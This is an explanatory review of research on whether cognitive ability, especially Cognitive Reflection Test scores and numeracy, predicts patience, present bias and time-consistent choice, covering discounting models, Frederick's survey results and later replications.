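# Whether higher cognitive ability predicts patience and time-consistent choice

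## What patience and time consistency mean and how they are measured

Cognitive ability is what tests of intelligence, reasoning, numeracy and cognitive reflection measure. People who score higher on these tests tend to choose larger, later rewards over smaller, sooner ones somewhat more often. Psychologists and economists have studied this relation for more than sixty years, usually by giving the same people a test and a set of choices between sums of money at different dates. Patience and time consistency are easily confused. Patience is how much a person values later rewards relative to sooner ones. Time consistency is whether a person who planned to wait does so when the date arrives, if nothing relevant has changed.

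In 1834, before mental testing existed, the political economist John Rae argued in *Statement of Some New Principles on the Subject of Political Economy* that strong intellectual powers, and the reflective habits that come with them, make people see the future "in its legitimate force" and urge them to provide for it. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, quotes the passage as an early statement of the view that more intelligent people discount future rewards less. This view concerns patience, and testing whether reflective people also stick to their plans requires different evidence.

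### Two models of discounting

Economists describe both properties with a discount function, D(t), the weight that a person puts today on a benefit t periods away. A benefit available now has a weight of 1. In the standard model, which Paul Samuelson set out in 1937, the weight shrinks by the same factor in every period:

D(t) = δᵗ

Delta (δ) is the discount factor. With a delta of 0.8 a week, a benefit one week away has 80% of its immediate value and a benefit two weeks away has 64%. The discount rate, −ln δ, is the speed of this decline, here about 22% a week. Psychologists call the decline delay discounting. A patient person has a low discount rate, and so a delta close to 1.

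This model, which economists call exponential discounting, guarantees time consistency. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2019) give a short proof in *Measuring Time Preferences*. If one benefit is s weeks away and another comes k weeks after it, the relative weight of the later one is δˢ⁺ᵏ / δˢ = δᵏ, which does not depend on s. The person's view of the trade between them therefore stays the same as the two dates draw nearer. The proof works for any δ, so a person can be extremely impatient and never depart from a plan. Among models that add up discounted benefits and apply the same discount function on every date, only the exponential form yields time consistency.

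The beta-delta model, which goes back to Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak in 1968 and to David Laibson in 1997, adds one parameter:

D(0) = 1, and D(t) = βδᵗ for every t from 1 onwards

A beta below 1 lowers the value of everything later than now, which creates present bias, and delta lowers it further for each period of delay. Next week therefore has a weight of βδ relative to now. Viewed from now, week 5 has a weight of δ relative to week 4, because beta applies to both weeks and cancels. When week 4 arrives, that weight falls to βδ, and the person disagrees with the earlier plan.

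Anna, Ben and Carla each choose between $100 sooner and $120 a week later. We assume for now that they value money in proportion to its amount and spend it when they get it. Anna has a delta of 0.8 a week and no present bias. Ben has a beta of 0.7 and a delta of 1. Carla has a delta of 0.95 and no present bias. Each cell below gives the discounted value of the $100 and then of the $120.

| | Today, about today or next week | Today, about week 4 or week 5 | In week 4, about week 4 or week 5 |
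|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 100 against 96: takes $100 | 41 against 39: plans to take $100 | 100 against 96: takes $100 |
| Ben | 100 against 84: takes $100 | 70 against 84: plans to wait | 100 against 84: takes $100 |
| Carla | 100 against 114: waits | 81 against 93: plans to wait | 100 against 114: waits |

Anna and Carla are both consistent, but Anna is impatient and Carla is patient. Ben does not discount for a delay from one future week to the next, and he sincerely plans to wait for the $120, but he takes the $100 when it is due.

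Anna and Ben give the same answer in the first column. A study that offers only choices between a reward now and a reward later measures the product βδ, so a relation between test scores and those choices could come from either parameter. A study that looks for reversals can also miss present bias, because a beta-delta chooser reverses a plan only when the ratio of the sooner sum to the later one is between βδ and δ. For Ben those limits are 0.7 and 1, so with a sooner sum of $100 he reverses when the later sum is between $100 and about $143, and at $150 he always waits. Someone with Ben's beta and Anna's delta would take $100 over $120 at every distance, and so would look consistent on this pair despite strong present bias.

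Some people expect to reverse their choices and limit their future options to prevent it. Cohen and colleagues review a field experiment in the rural Philippines in which about a quarter of the subjects put savings into an account that restricted withdrawals, though it paid the same interest rate as an unrestricted account. An exponential discounter has nothing to gain from the restriction. Refusing such an account is weak evidence of time consistency, because a person with present bias who does not expect to reverse their choices will also refuse it.

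### Choice lists, and a third property

The most common measurement tool is the choice list, a table of paired options in which one option improves with each row. A person might choose between $10 today and $11 tomorrow, then between $10 today and $12 tomorrow, and so on. At some row, the person should switch from the sooner payment to the later one, and that row shows roughly where they value the two equally.

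Some people switch more than once on a list. Someone might take $11 tomorrow over $10 today but, two rows further down, take $10 today over $13 tomorrow, which no stable preference for more money can explain. Choice consistency is the absence of such contradictions within one session, and it is distinct from both patience and time consistency. A respondent who ticks the sooner payment in every row has perfect choice consistency but looks very impatient. Ben would switch exactly once on each list, today and in week 4, and would still break his plan. A respondent who ticks boxes at random is choice-inconsistent, and a researcher can learn little about any discount rate from the answers. This matters for cognitive ability because a test score could plausibly predict choice consistency, and random error, or noise, can be mistaken for a preference.

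Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2011), in *Which Measures of Time Preference Best Predict Outcomes?*, show how researchers get both beta and delta out of one session. They gave trainee truck drivers 28 choices. The later payment was always $80, while the sooner payment fell from $75 to $45 in steps of $5. Four blocks of seven choices covered four pairs of dates: today or tomorrow, today or five days on, two days or nine days on, and two days or thirty days on. If x is the sooner amount at which a person switches, and t is the gap in days, the model implies

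log(x / 80) = log β + t log δ

when the sooner date is today. When both dates lie in the future, log β drops out. The researchers fitted these equations to each person's four switching points.

Suppose a respondent switches at $60 when choosing between a payment in two days and $80 in nine days. Then δ⁷ = 60/80 = 0.75, and her daily delta is about 0.96. With that delta and no present bias, she should value about $65 today as much as $80 in five days. If she accepts $55 today instead, her beta is the ratio of $55 to that amount, or about 0.84. The amounts on the list limit how precise these estimates can be. In the block that compares today with tomorrow, a person has to give up at least $5 of the $80 to avoid a one-day wait, so anyone who discounts by less than about 6% a day waits in every row and looks fully patient.

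### Why one day is not enough

When researchers estimate beta from a single session, they use only the first two columns of the table above. They have to infer the third column, which is what the person does when the date comes.

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguishes time consistency from two related properties, stationarity and time invariance. Preferences are stationary if, on a given day, the ranking of two payments depends on the amounts and the gap between the dates, but not on how far away the pair is. They are time-invariant if the person ranks payments the same way on every calendar date, counting delays from that date. In the table, stationarity means that the first column matches the second, time invariance that the first matches the third, and time consistency that the second matches the third. If any two of these properties hold, so does the third. A difference between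 the first two columns therefore shows time inconsistency only if preferences are time-invariant between today and week 4, which most experimenters take for granted.

A person can have good reasons for preferences that are not stationary. A student whose rent is due in week 4 may prefer $120 next week to $100 today, but prefer $100 in week 4 to $120 in week 5. Her preferences are not stationary, because her choice changes when both payments are delayed by the same amount. She is still time-consistent if she takes the $100 in week 4 as planned. A researcher who treats every departure from stationarity as a lapse of self-control would misclassify her. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that stationarity has no intuitive appeal of its own, whereas agreement with one's future self has some.

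Halevy had first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia complete lists of choices between $100 and a sum between $99 and $110 paid one week later. In one list the $100 was due immediately, and in another it was due in four weeks. Four weeks later, the students chose again. They knew from the start that they would choose twice and that either set of answers might determine their payment. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 56 kept exactly to their earlier choice and 61 changed it. Judging by first-day answers alone would have misclassified 40 of them. Of these, 25 had made stationary choices (the same for both payment dates) but later changed, and 15 had made non-stationary choices but kept to their plan. Counting students who moved by only one row on the list as consistent raises the consistent share from 48% to almost 60%. In a second version, with 59 students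 who did not know that they would choose again, 42% kept exactly to their earlier choice.

Of the 61 students who changed their plans, 37 moved towards the immediate payment, as present bias predicts, and the other 24 became more patient. The numbers were too small for Halevy to rule out an even split. Changing a choice from one date to a later one is direct evidence against time consistency, but present bias is only one possible cause. Others include a change in circumstances and error.

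### What choices about money can reveal

Lack of cash explains part of the drift. In the same experiment, 25 students chose the immediate $100 in every row of a list at least once, and only four of them gave the same answers on both dates. Students who were short of money on one date but not the other would behave this way whatever their underlying discount rate.

Many other studies have the same problem. Cohen and colleagues searched the empirical literature and found that more than 60% of 222 papers relied on choices between receiving money sooner or later. Strictly speaking, a discount rate applies to benefits such as eating or resting, and people need not spend money on these the day they receive it. In the textbook model of lifetime saving, a person who receives a windfall of $100 at age 20 spends only about a penny more a day, so the date of payment has almost no bearing on when they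 enjoy the money.

Borrowing makes it harder to infer discount rates from choices between earlier and later payments. Suppose a person can borrow and lend freely at 5% a year. The sensible choice is to take any later payment that returns more than 5% and, if the person is impatient, to borrow and spend now. The choice then depends on the interest rate, and on whether the person noticed it, and doesn't reveal the discount rate. An able but very impatient person could therefore appear patient on a choice list.

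There is direct evidence that people's circumstances affect their answers. Cohen and colleagues describe a study by Erin Krupka and Melvin Stephens that used repeated surveys of 1,194 people between 1972 and 1974. The return people demanded for waiting fell when their household finances improved, but rose by 35 percentage points over the whole period. Inflation and tighter budgets explain such a large rise more easily than a change in how much people care about the future does. In an experiment described in the same review, more than half of the people who chose an immediate cheque over a larger one two weeks later took more than two weeks to cash it. They are unlikely to have wanted the money for immediate consumption.

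Trust also matters, because a participant who doubts that the experimenter will pay next month has a reason to take less money today, and that choice looks exactly like impatience. The drivers' employer backed the study by Burks and colleagues, which made the promise of payment more credible. Frederick adds other good reasons for preferring money now: the person may expect to be richer later and so need the money less, interest rates may rise, and inflation may reduce the value of the later sum. Wealth and education plausibly affect several of these considerations, and both tend to correlate with test scores.

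The discount rate calculated from a person's choices also depends on how much an extra dollar is worth to someone who already has many. The same review includes two studies of Danish adults that treated this differently. One assumed that value rises in proportion to the amount and estimated an average discount rate of 28% a year. The other used choices between gambles to estimate how quickly the value of extra money declines, and its average was about 10%.

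Cohen and colleagues conclude that present bias is usually weak in choices about money, and they report two experiments that found stronger effects elsewhere. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger had people work on real tasks and let them revise their earlier plans. They estimated more present bias for effort (a beta of 0.90) than for money (0.97). The effect was larger for food. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen had people choose a snack for the following week and, without warning, let them choose again when the time came. People picked unhealthy snacks 51% of the time in advance and 83% of the time on the spot. If a study finds no relation between cognitive ability and present bias for money, one possible reason is that its participants showed little present bias.

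Many studies ask about hypothetical payments instead of making real ones. Cohen and colleagues found little evidence that the two yield systematically different answers, although several of the comparisons they cite had 40 participants or fewer. *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* reports a larger comparison, with 2,043 participants in Spain, Nigeria and the United Kingdom, and concludes that the two give the same results. Real payments also have a drawback, because collecting money later often takes more effort than taking it now. Even if real and hypothetical payments yield the same answers on average, people of high and low cognitive ability may respond differently to hypothetical ones.

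### Ability tests and the size of a correlation

Studies assess cognitive ability with different tests. Burks and colleagues measured nonverbal reasoning with a computerised test in the style of Raven's matrices, in which people complete visual patterns. They also measured numeracy by asking people to add, subtract and compare numbers. The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) consists of three problems, each with a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. Other studies use school entrance examinations, or measure working memory, the capacity to hold and manipulate information for a short time. Scores on different mental tests correlate positively, and the common factor behind them is called general intelligence, or g. A result for one test may not hold for another, especially when the test and the choice list both require arithmetic.

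Researchers usually report the relation as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no linear relation. Studies that record discounting instead of patience give the same relation with a minus sign. Few readers have a feel for what a correlation of 0.12 amounts to, and Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, offers a translation into odds. Draw two people at random and ask how likely it is that the one with the higher test score is also the more patient one. If both measures follow a joint normal distribution, the answer is

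probability = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

The chance that the higher scorer in a pair is also the more patient is 50% with no correlation, about 54% at r = 0.12, and about 57% at r = 0.23. These figures are approximate because answers to choice lists often bunch at the ends, among people who always wait or never do.

Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation in patience that is linearly associated with the test score, which is 1.4% for r = 0.12 and 5.3% for r = 0.23. These shares are small, but not unusually small for this field. According to Cohen and colleagues, measures of time preference explain less than 5% of the differences between people in nearly all the economic behaviour that researchers have tried to predict with them.

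## Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test and choices about money over time

In a Princeton study that measured patience with real and hypothetical rewards, people who missed a short puzzle about a bat and a ball were significantly less patient than people who solved it. Frederick added two similar puzzles and named the set the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). He then compared people's CRT scores with their answers to 17 questions about time. Nearly all of these questions concern patience, and none directly tests time consistency.

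### The three problems

Frederick describes the CRT as a measure of the ability or disposition to resist the first answer that comes to mind. Solving the problems also takes some numeracy, which may explain part of the results.

- A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat is a dollar dearer. What does the ball cost? The tempting answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents.
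- Five machines make five widgets in five minutes. How long do 100 machines need for 100 widgets? The tempting answer is 100 minutes. Each machine takes five minutes to make one widget, so the right answer is 5.
- A patch of lily pads doubles in size daily and fills a lake on day 48. On which day did it fill half the lake? The tempting answer is 24, and the right one is 47.

Frederick offers several pieces of evidence that the wrong answer comes to mind first, even for people who end up with the right one. The answers 10, 100 and 24 are by far the most common mistakes. People who solved the first problem had often written 10 cents in the margin and crossed it out in favour of 5, but never the other way round. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of respondents would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%, presumably because they had noticed the tempting wrong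 answer. People also do much better on a problem that has no tempting answer, though its arithmetic is no simpler. In that problem, a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together, and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel (which costs 12 cents).

Between January 2003 and early 2005, 3,428 people took the test in 35 separate studies. Most were undergraduates at universities in the American Midwest and Northeast, who received $8 for a 45-minute questionnaire. Others answered online or while waiting for a fireworks display in Boston. A third of respondents solved none of the problems, and 17% solved all three. Frederick mainly compares these two groups and reports that people who solved one or two problems usually fell between them.

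Leaving out the middle half of the sample makes the contrast look sharper than it is across everyone. But students at selective universities vary less in ability than the general population, so Frederick expects larger gaps in a representative sample. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 48% of respondents solved all three problems, compared with 5% at the University of Toledo. Comparing low and high scorers therefore partly means comparing students at different universities, who may also differ in how badly they need money this month.

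### What low and high scorers chose

Most of the items were hypothetical choices between a smaller benefit soon and a larger one later. The table gives the share of each group that chose the patient option, and how many people answered. The annual returns are calculated from the sums, assuming that yearly instalments start after one year.

| Patient option and its alternative | Annual return on the patient option | Low scorers | High scorers |
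|---|---|---|---|
| $3,800 next month, over $3,400 this month | 280% | 35% of 611 | 60% of 196 |
| $140 next year, over $100 now | 40% | 22% of 409 | 37% of 297 |
| $1,100 in ten years, over $100 now | 27% | 47% of 283 | 57% of 208 |
| $100 in ten years, over $9 now | 27% | 40% of 364 | 46% of 277 |
| $1,000 in ten years, over $40 now | 38% | 50% of 135 | 59% of 83 |
| $20 a year for 7 years, over $100 now | 9% | 28% of 60 | 43% of 28 |
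| $100 a year for 10 years, over $400 now | 21% | 64% of 44 | 72% of 43 |
| $100 a year for 25 years, over $1,000 now | 9% | 52% of 295 | 49% of 99 |
| Losing $1,000 this year, over losing $2,000 next year | 100% | 78% of 166 | 73% of 86 |
| A 45-minute massage in November, over 30 minutes in two weeks | – | 28% of 272 | 27% of 126 |
| Having a tooth pulled today, over in two weeks | – | 59% of 430 | 65% of 242 |

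The gap between the groups is 25 percentage points for a wait of one month and 15 points for a wait of one year. For single payments in ten years, it is between 6 and 10 points, and is significant at the 5% level only for the choice between $100 and $1,100. The gap is not significant for any of the choices between a lump sum and yearly instalments. Frederick concludes that CRT scores have a weak relation, or none, to choices over long horizons.

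Some of these null results are weak evidence that the groups don't differ. Only 88 people in the two groups chose between $100 now and $20 a year for seven years, and the gap among them was also 15 points. The evidence is stronger for the choice between $9 now and $100 in ten years, where 641 people answered and the gap was 6 points, and for the 25 yearly payments, where 394 people answered and the low scorers were slightly more patient.

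Two further items measured how much money people would give up to avoid waiting. Frederick asked for the most they would pay to receive a book overnight instead of in two weeks. Low scorers offered $4.54 on average and high scorers $2.18. The other item used a series of choices to find the smallest payment in four days that people would prefer to $170 in two months, and one respondent would actually receive a payment he or she had chosen. The average was $116 for low scorers and $133 for high scorers. At these averages, low scorers wanted about 47% more money for a wait of less than two months, and high scorers wanted about 28% more.

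Only 154 people answered the real-money question. But both of its payments were in the future, so present bias cannot have caused the gap on this question, though it could have contributed to the gaps on most of the other money choices.

Frederick included the questions about a massage and having a tooth pulled as purer measures of time preference, because they involve pleasure and pain instead of money. Low and high scorers chose the longer, later massage equally often, and the six-point gap between them on the tooth question could have been due to chance.

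None of the 17 items shows whether people keep to a plan. Frederick did not offer the same two sums at both a near and a distant date, and nobody chose again when a payment fell due. The closest item is a question about procrastination. Low and high scorers gave almost the same answer, and both groups thought they procrastinated more than their peers. This is weak evidence that CRT scores are unrelated to time consistency, because only 157 people answered the question and people may misjudge their own procrastination. High scorers described themselves as less impulsive but, oddly, also said they thought less about their future.

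### Why one month differs from ten years

Frederick explains the pattern by the return that each choice offers. Waiting a month for $3,800 instead of $3,400 brings 11.8% more, and a year of such months would multiply the money almost fourfold:

(3,800 / 3,400)¹² ≈ 3.80

Someone who takes the $3,400 therefore turns down a return of 280% a year. For $9 now against $100 in ten years, the yearly factor is the tenth root of the ratio:

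(100 / 9)^(1/10) ≈ 1.27

This is a return of 27% a year, and both figures are compound returns. A person would value the two payments equally at the corresponding discount rates, −ln δ, of 133% and 24% a year.

Inflation and doubt that a promise will be kept can justify demanding a 27% annual return to wait for money. Suppose that the promise has a 15% chance of failing each year, prices rise by 3% a year, and the person could earn 5% above inflation on other investments. The promise of $100 in ten years is then worth 100 × 0.85¹⁰ / (1.03¹⁰ × 1.05¹⁰), or about $9, so even someone with no impatience could reasonably take $9 now. Under the same assumptions, $3,800 next month is worth about $3,724 this month, far more than the $3,400 on offer. Someone who thinks carefully therefore has a strong reason to wait in the one-month choice but little reason to favor either option in the ten-year choice,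 and low and high scorers differ much more on the one-month choice.

The explanation also fits the choice between $1,000 now and $100 a year for 25 years. Waiting returns only about 9% a year, and high and low scorers hardly differed in their choices. High scorers also reported more worry about inflation, which suggests that they take such background conditions into account. Frederick points out that this finding is ambiguous, because inflation is a reason to take the money now.

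The massage item is harder to explain in this way. Frederick thinks that reflection should favour the longer massage, since a person will probably still be alive, stressed and fond of massages in November. But high scorers were no more willing to wait for it, as they should have been if reflection made people better at seeing reasons to wait in general. The result fits better with an advantage in handling sums of money. The shipping item complicates that reading, because low scorers offered twice as much as high scorers to avoid waiting for a book, which looks like a dislike of waiting itself. Frederick leaves open whether cognitive reflection affects time preference itself or only the recognition of a good return.

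### How strong the relation is

Frederick measured each person's patience as the share of time items on which they gave the patient response. Across 3,099 people, this share had a correlation of 0.12 with CRT scores.

This relation is weak, even though low and high scorers differed by 25 points on one of the study's questions. That question alone implies a correlation of only about 0.22 between score group (low or high) and choosing to wait. The index combines that question with others on which the groups did not differ, and it also includes people who solved one or two problems.

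Other ability tests gave different results. Scores on the verbal part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, had a correlation of 0.15 with the index, and scores on the ACT, a rival exam, had a correlation of 0.10. Scores on the mathematics part of the SAT were not significantly correlated with it. Scores on the Wonderlic Personnel Test, a 12-minute intelligence test that employers use to assess applicants, had a correlation of zero among 837 people. The Wonderlic and the CRT measure overlapping abilities, since their scores are correlated at 0.43, but a researcher who had used only the Wonderlic would have found no link between intelligence and patience. These comparisons are rough because different respondents answered different time items. Frederick also compared the CRT with each of the other tests among people who had taken both, and the CRT was usually still a slightly better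 predictor.

Sex might explain some of the relation, but not all of it, because the short-horizon gaps between high and low scorers appear within each sex. Men scored higher on the CRT (1.47 problems correct on average, against 1.03 for women), and they made up two-thirds of the high scorers and one-third of the low scorers. The gap between high and low scorers is wider among women on all four money choices that Frederick splits by sex, though the difference between the sexes is not reliable on any one of them. Among women, 39% of low scorers and 67% of high scorers would wait a month for $3,800, compared with 39% and 60% among men. The share who would wait ten years for $1,100 rather than take $100 rose from 43% to 57% among women but was 58% and 56% among men. Frederick reports the same pattern for the other ability tests. He had not expected it and offers no explanation.

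### Replications

Most later studies also found that people with higher CRT scores are more patient, but the size of the correlation depends heavily on the questions asked. Shenhav, Rand and Greene (2017), in *The relationship between intertemporal choice and following the path of least resistance*, report the largest of these replications. They estimated discount rates from nine choices between a sum today and a larger sum some days later, such as $34 today or $50 in 30 days. Among 2,286 people, most of whom answered online, the correlation between CRT scores and discount rates was −0.25. At that correlation, the person with the higher score in a random pair is the more patient one about 58% of the time. The relation is twice as strong as Frederick's, perhaps partly because all nine choices involve money and short waits, the kind of choice on which his groups differed most.

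In one sample of 321 people, Shenhav and colleagues also gave tests of vocabulary and of reasoning with visual patterns. Neither score was significantly related to discounting, while the CRT still correlated with it at −0.16. They conclude that general cognitive ability cannot account for the link. Frederick's result for the Wonderlic is consistent with this conclusion, but a correlation of 0.1 between intelligence and discounting could easily go undetected in a sample of 321. As Shenhav and colleagues acknowledge, the study concerns patience and cannot isolate present bias, because every choice included a payment today.

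In a German experiment, nearly everyone chose to wait for more money, so test scores could predict little. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cognitive Abilities and Behavioral Biases*, let 564 people, most of them students, choose between an immediate bank transfer and 10% more after a month. Six participants, drawn by lot, would receive real prizes. Of those who had solved at most one CRT problem, 12.9% took the money at once, compared with 8.1% of those who had solved two or three. The abstract of the 2009 journal version describes test scores as significantly related to time preferences, but in the 2008 version this difference is significant only at the 10% level. The monthly return was close to the 11.8% in Frederick's one-month choice, which most of his low scorers had turned down. Real prizes may have made a difference, and the German participants also did much better on the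 CRT, solving 2.05 problems on average.

*Correlations of cognitive reflection with judgments and choices* (Campitelli and Labollita, 2010) reports a correlation of −0.01 between CRT scores and patient choices among 157 volunteers in Buenos Aires who answered some of Frederick's questions. Three-quarters of all choices were impatient, and 59% of the participants solved none of the CRT problems. Campitelli and Labollita suggest that inflation made everyone discount heavily, since prices in Argentina had risen by 25.7% in 2007 and 23% in 2008. With inflation at 25%, a payment of 140 in a year buys only 12% more than 100 does now. The study is also too small to contradict Frederick's correlation of 0.12, because its result is compatible with any true correlation between about −0.17 and 0.15.

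Two other replications extend the result beyond Western countries. Albaity, Rahman and Shahidul (2014), in *Cognitive reflection test and behavioral biases in Malaysia*, tested 880 university students and found a relation between CRT scores and time preference. Sajid and Li (2019), in *The role of cognitive reflection in decision making*, surveyed 601 managers at 200 companies on the Pakistan Stock Exchange. They asked the managers to imagine winning two million rupees and to choose between taking the prize at once and waiting a month for 5% more. CRT scores correlated at −0.15 with taking the prize at once. The reported percentages imply that about 60% of the managers who solved none of the problems would take it immediately, against about 43% of those who solved two or three. The managers were experienced financial decision-makers, so the relation is not confined to students, but the evidence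 from this survey rests on one hypothetical question.

*A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test* reports that 44% of 2,272 people in a community sample had seen problems like those in the CRT before. These people scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher than the rest, and were younger and better educated. Some high scorers in recent studies may therefore have remembered the answers, which would add noise to the test and could tie its scores more closely to education.

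### Whether high scorers make the better choice

If people with higher scores choose to wait more often, one might infer that waiting is the right answer. Frederick traces this idea to the statistician Leonard Savage, who argued in 1954 that people should move towards the correct choice as they understand a decision better. In 2000, the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West extended the argument from understanding to intelligence. Some critics had claimed that apparent errors in reasoning experiments are equally good answers to a different reading of the question. Stanovich and West replied that if more able people tend to give the standard answer, the alternatives are probably not equally good.

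The psychologist Robert Sternberg rejected this inference in the same year. He wrote that people with high SAT scores are good at certain kinds of thinking but have "no monopoly on quality of thinking". Frederick suggests testing how many people share Sternberg's view by offering them a choice between a sure $500 and a 15% chance of $1,000,000, and telling them the average test scores of those who had chosen each option. People who share Sternberg's view should not change their choice when they learn the scores.

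Frederick thinks that whether to copy the preferences of people with higher cognitive ability depends on the decision. It makes sense to copy a brilliant neighbour's choice of mortgage, he argues, but Einstein's preference for apples is no reason to give up oranges. His survey results only partly fit this distinction. CRT scores were unrelated to preferences between apples and oranges, Pepsi and Coke, or beer and wine, as one would expect of pure tastes. But 67% of low scorers preferred *People* magazine to the *New Yorker*, while 64% of high scorers preferred the *New Yorker*. Few would say the low scorers were mistaken about which magazine they enjoy, so a correlation with ability cannot by itself identify the correct preference.

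The case for waiting a month for $3,800 instead of taking $3,400 now does not depend on the correlation between test scores and patience. A person who wants to spend $3,400 now and can borrow at 20% a year could take out a loan, repay about $3,452 a month later, and have nearly $350 left over. This works however impatient the person is, but only if the promised money is reliable and a loan is available. The argument is much weaker for waiting ten years for $100, because a borrower would have to carry the loan for a decade and risk never receiving the money. Borrowing does not help with the choice between massages, and neither do the test scores, because low and high scorers chose the longer massage equally often.

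## Skill with numbers as an explanation

A person who waits a month for $3,800 instead of taking $3,400 now may have resisted the temptation to take the money early. Or she may have noticed that about 12% a month is a very high return. Either could link CRT scores to patience, because reflection and numeracy both raise scores on the test. If high scorers wait mainly because they see how good the offer is, the link is weak evidence about how much they care about the future.

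### Separating reflection from calculation

Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, separated the two skills by looking at which wrong answers people gave. On the bat-and-ball problem, someone who answers 10 cents has accepted the tempting answer. Someone who answers 1 cent has avoided it but failed to find the right one. The researchers gave each person two scores:

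reflection = answers other than the tempting one / all answers

calculation = correct answers / answers other than the tempting one

Suppose someone answers 5 cents, 100 minutes and day 12. She avoids the tempting answer on two of the three problems, so her reflection score is 2/3. One of those two answers is correct, so her calculation score is 1/2.

Frederick had assumed that anyone who catches the error in the bat-and-ball problem has practically solved it. In the first of two samples, which had 1,413 American adults, 78% gave the tempting answer of 10 cents, 14% gave the right answer and 8% gave another wrong answer. So more than a third of those who avoided the tempting answer still got the problem wrong. Sinayev and Peters also cite an experiment in which 58% of people failed problems like the one about the banana and the bagel, which have no tempting answer.

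Only the second sample, 1,478 members of an online panel run by the RAND Corporation, made a choice about time. They answered the three original problems and a six-question numeracy test, and chose between having their actual survey payment mailed immediately and having 10% more mailed ten days later. That return compounds to more than 3,000% a year, but it is only an extra $2 on a $20 payment. Because one option was immediate, the choice could reflect present bias as well as the discount rate, and it does not test time consistency.

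Reflection scores were essentially uncorrelated with this choice, while people with higher numeracy were significantly more likely to wait. Sinayev and Peters then averaged seven measures of poor decision-making, including impatience, overconfidence and inconsistent choices between gambles. After they adjusted for sex, age, education, income and non-numerical intelligence, reflection narrowly missed significance as a predictor of this average, and its effect disappeared once they added calculation. Calculation and numeracy both still predicted the average, but the full set of predictors explained only 7% of the differences between people. Because impatience was one of seven measures, this analysis is less direct evidence about patience than the simple correlations are.

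The split assumes that the tempting answer occurs to everyone first, and that any other answer shows the person checked it. A careless respondent who types 7 therefore gets credit for reflection. Sinayev and Peters removed the few people whose answers looked inattentive, and their results changed little. The split also leaves 24% of the RAND sample without a calculation score, because they gave the tempting answer every time. The researchers gave them a zero, so a low calculation score partly measures a lack of reflection. They got nearly the same results when they instead estimated the missing scores from other information.

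Defenders of cognitive reflection can reply that checking an answer takes arithmetic. To see that 10 cents is wrong, a person has to add it to $1.10. Reflection and numeracy had a correlation of 0.46 in the first sample, so an analysis that holds numeracy constant may remove some of the reflection it is meant to isolate. The reflection score also had a reliability of only 0.54, where 1 means no random error. Sinayev and Peters answer that numeracy, at about 0.65, was not much more reliable. They also suggest an explanation that preserves more of Frederick's account: perhaps everyone reflects enough when real money is at stake, and people then differ only in their arithmetic. Nearly all the choices Frederick gave people were hypothetical.

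### Tests of reflection with less arithmetic

*Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test* (Thomson and Oppenheimer, 2016) describes an alternative test built from four trick questions, found online, that need little calculation. One asks how much dirt is in a hole of a given size. The answer is none, but 84% of the 143 undergraduates who took the test at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave a positive amount. Their scores on the trick questions had a correlation of 0.31 with numeracy, compared with 0.58 for the original CRT.

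The students also judged whether eight short arguments were valid. One argument was that all flowers have petals and roses have petals, so roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises, and people have to set aside what they believe to notice this. The table gives the correlation of each test with six of Frederick's items. Asterisks mark correlations that are significant at the 5% level.

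| Item | Original CRT | Trick questions | Judging arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting a month for $3,800 over $3,400 | 0.05 | −0.08 | 0.15 |
| Waiting a year for $140 over $100 | 0.17* | 0.14 | 0.21* |
| Waiting ten years for $1,100 over $100 | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Smallest sum in four days preferred to $170 in two months | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.17* |
| Price offered for overnight delivery of a book | −0.24* | −0.14 | −0.20* |
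| Self-rated impulsiveness | −0.25* | −0.20* | −0.31* |

The results for the trick questions fit the arithmetic explanation, since a test with fewer numbers predicted patience about money less well. But the arguments contain no numbers, and scores on them predicted patience at least as well as the CRT did. This is the best evidence here that something other than arithmetic matters, but it is not strong. Scores on the arguments correlated at 0.47 with numeracy, and these simple correlations do not control for numeracy. With about 140 students, the differences between the columns could also easily be due to chance. The first row is uninformative because 89% of the students chose to wait.

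### Underestimating compound growth

A person can notice that an offer pays interest and still misjudge how much. At 10% a year, $100 grows in 20 years to

100 × 1.10²⁰ ≈ $673

At 10% interest a year, $100 grows to about $673 in 20 years. Someone who adds $10 for each year expects only 100 + 20 × 10 = $300, which leaves out $373 of interest on earlier interest. Economists call the tendency to underestimate compound growth exponential growth bias. Levy and Tasoff (2015), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, estimate that about a third of a representative American sample ignored compounding entirely, and find that people with a stronger bias had fewer assets.

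The same mistake leads people to underestimate the interest rate on a loan. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, used American surveys from the 1970s and 1980s that asked people how much they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase in 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. A person who expects to repay $1,200 might answer 20%. The true annual rate is about 35%, because with monthly repayments the borrower owes the full $1,000 only at the start. Households with a stronger bias borrowed more, saved less and preferred shorter maturities, even after Stango and Zinman controlled for many other household characteristics.

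An impatient household would also borrow more and save less, so an economist who looked only at its savings could mistake poor arithmetic for a high discount rate. But Stango and Zinman found that more biased households used financial advice more and benefited more from it, which is more consistent with an error than with a preference for spending now.

*Individual Preferences and the Exponential Growth Bias* argues that researchers need to measure preferences separately from the bias, because either can lead to the same choice. For example, suppose two people can take $100 now or leave it for 20 years at 10% annual interest. The first would wait for $400 but expects only $300. The second correctly expects $673 but would wait only for $800. Both take the $100, the first because they underestimate the growth and the second because they are very impatient.

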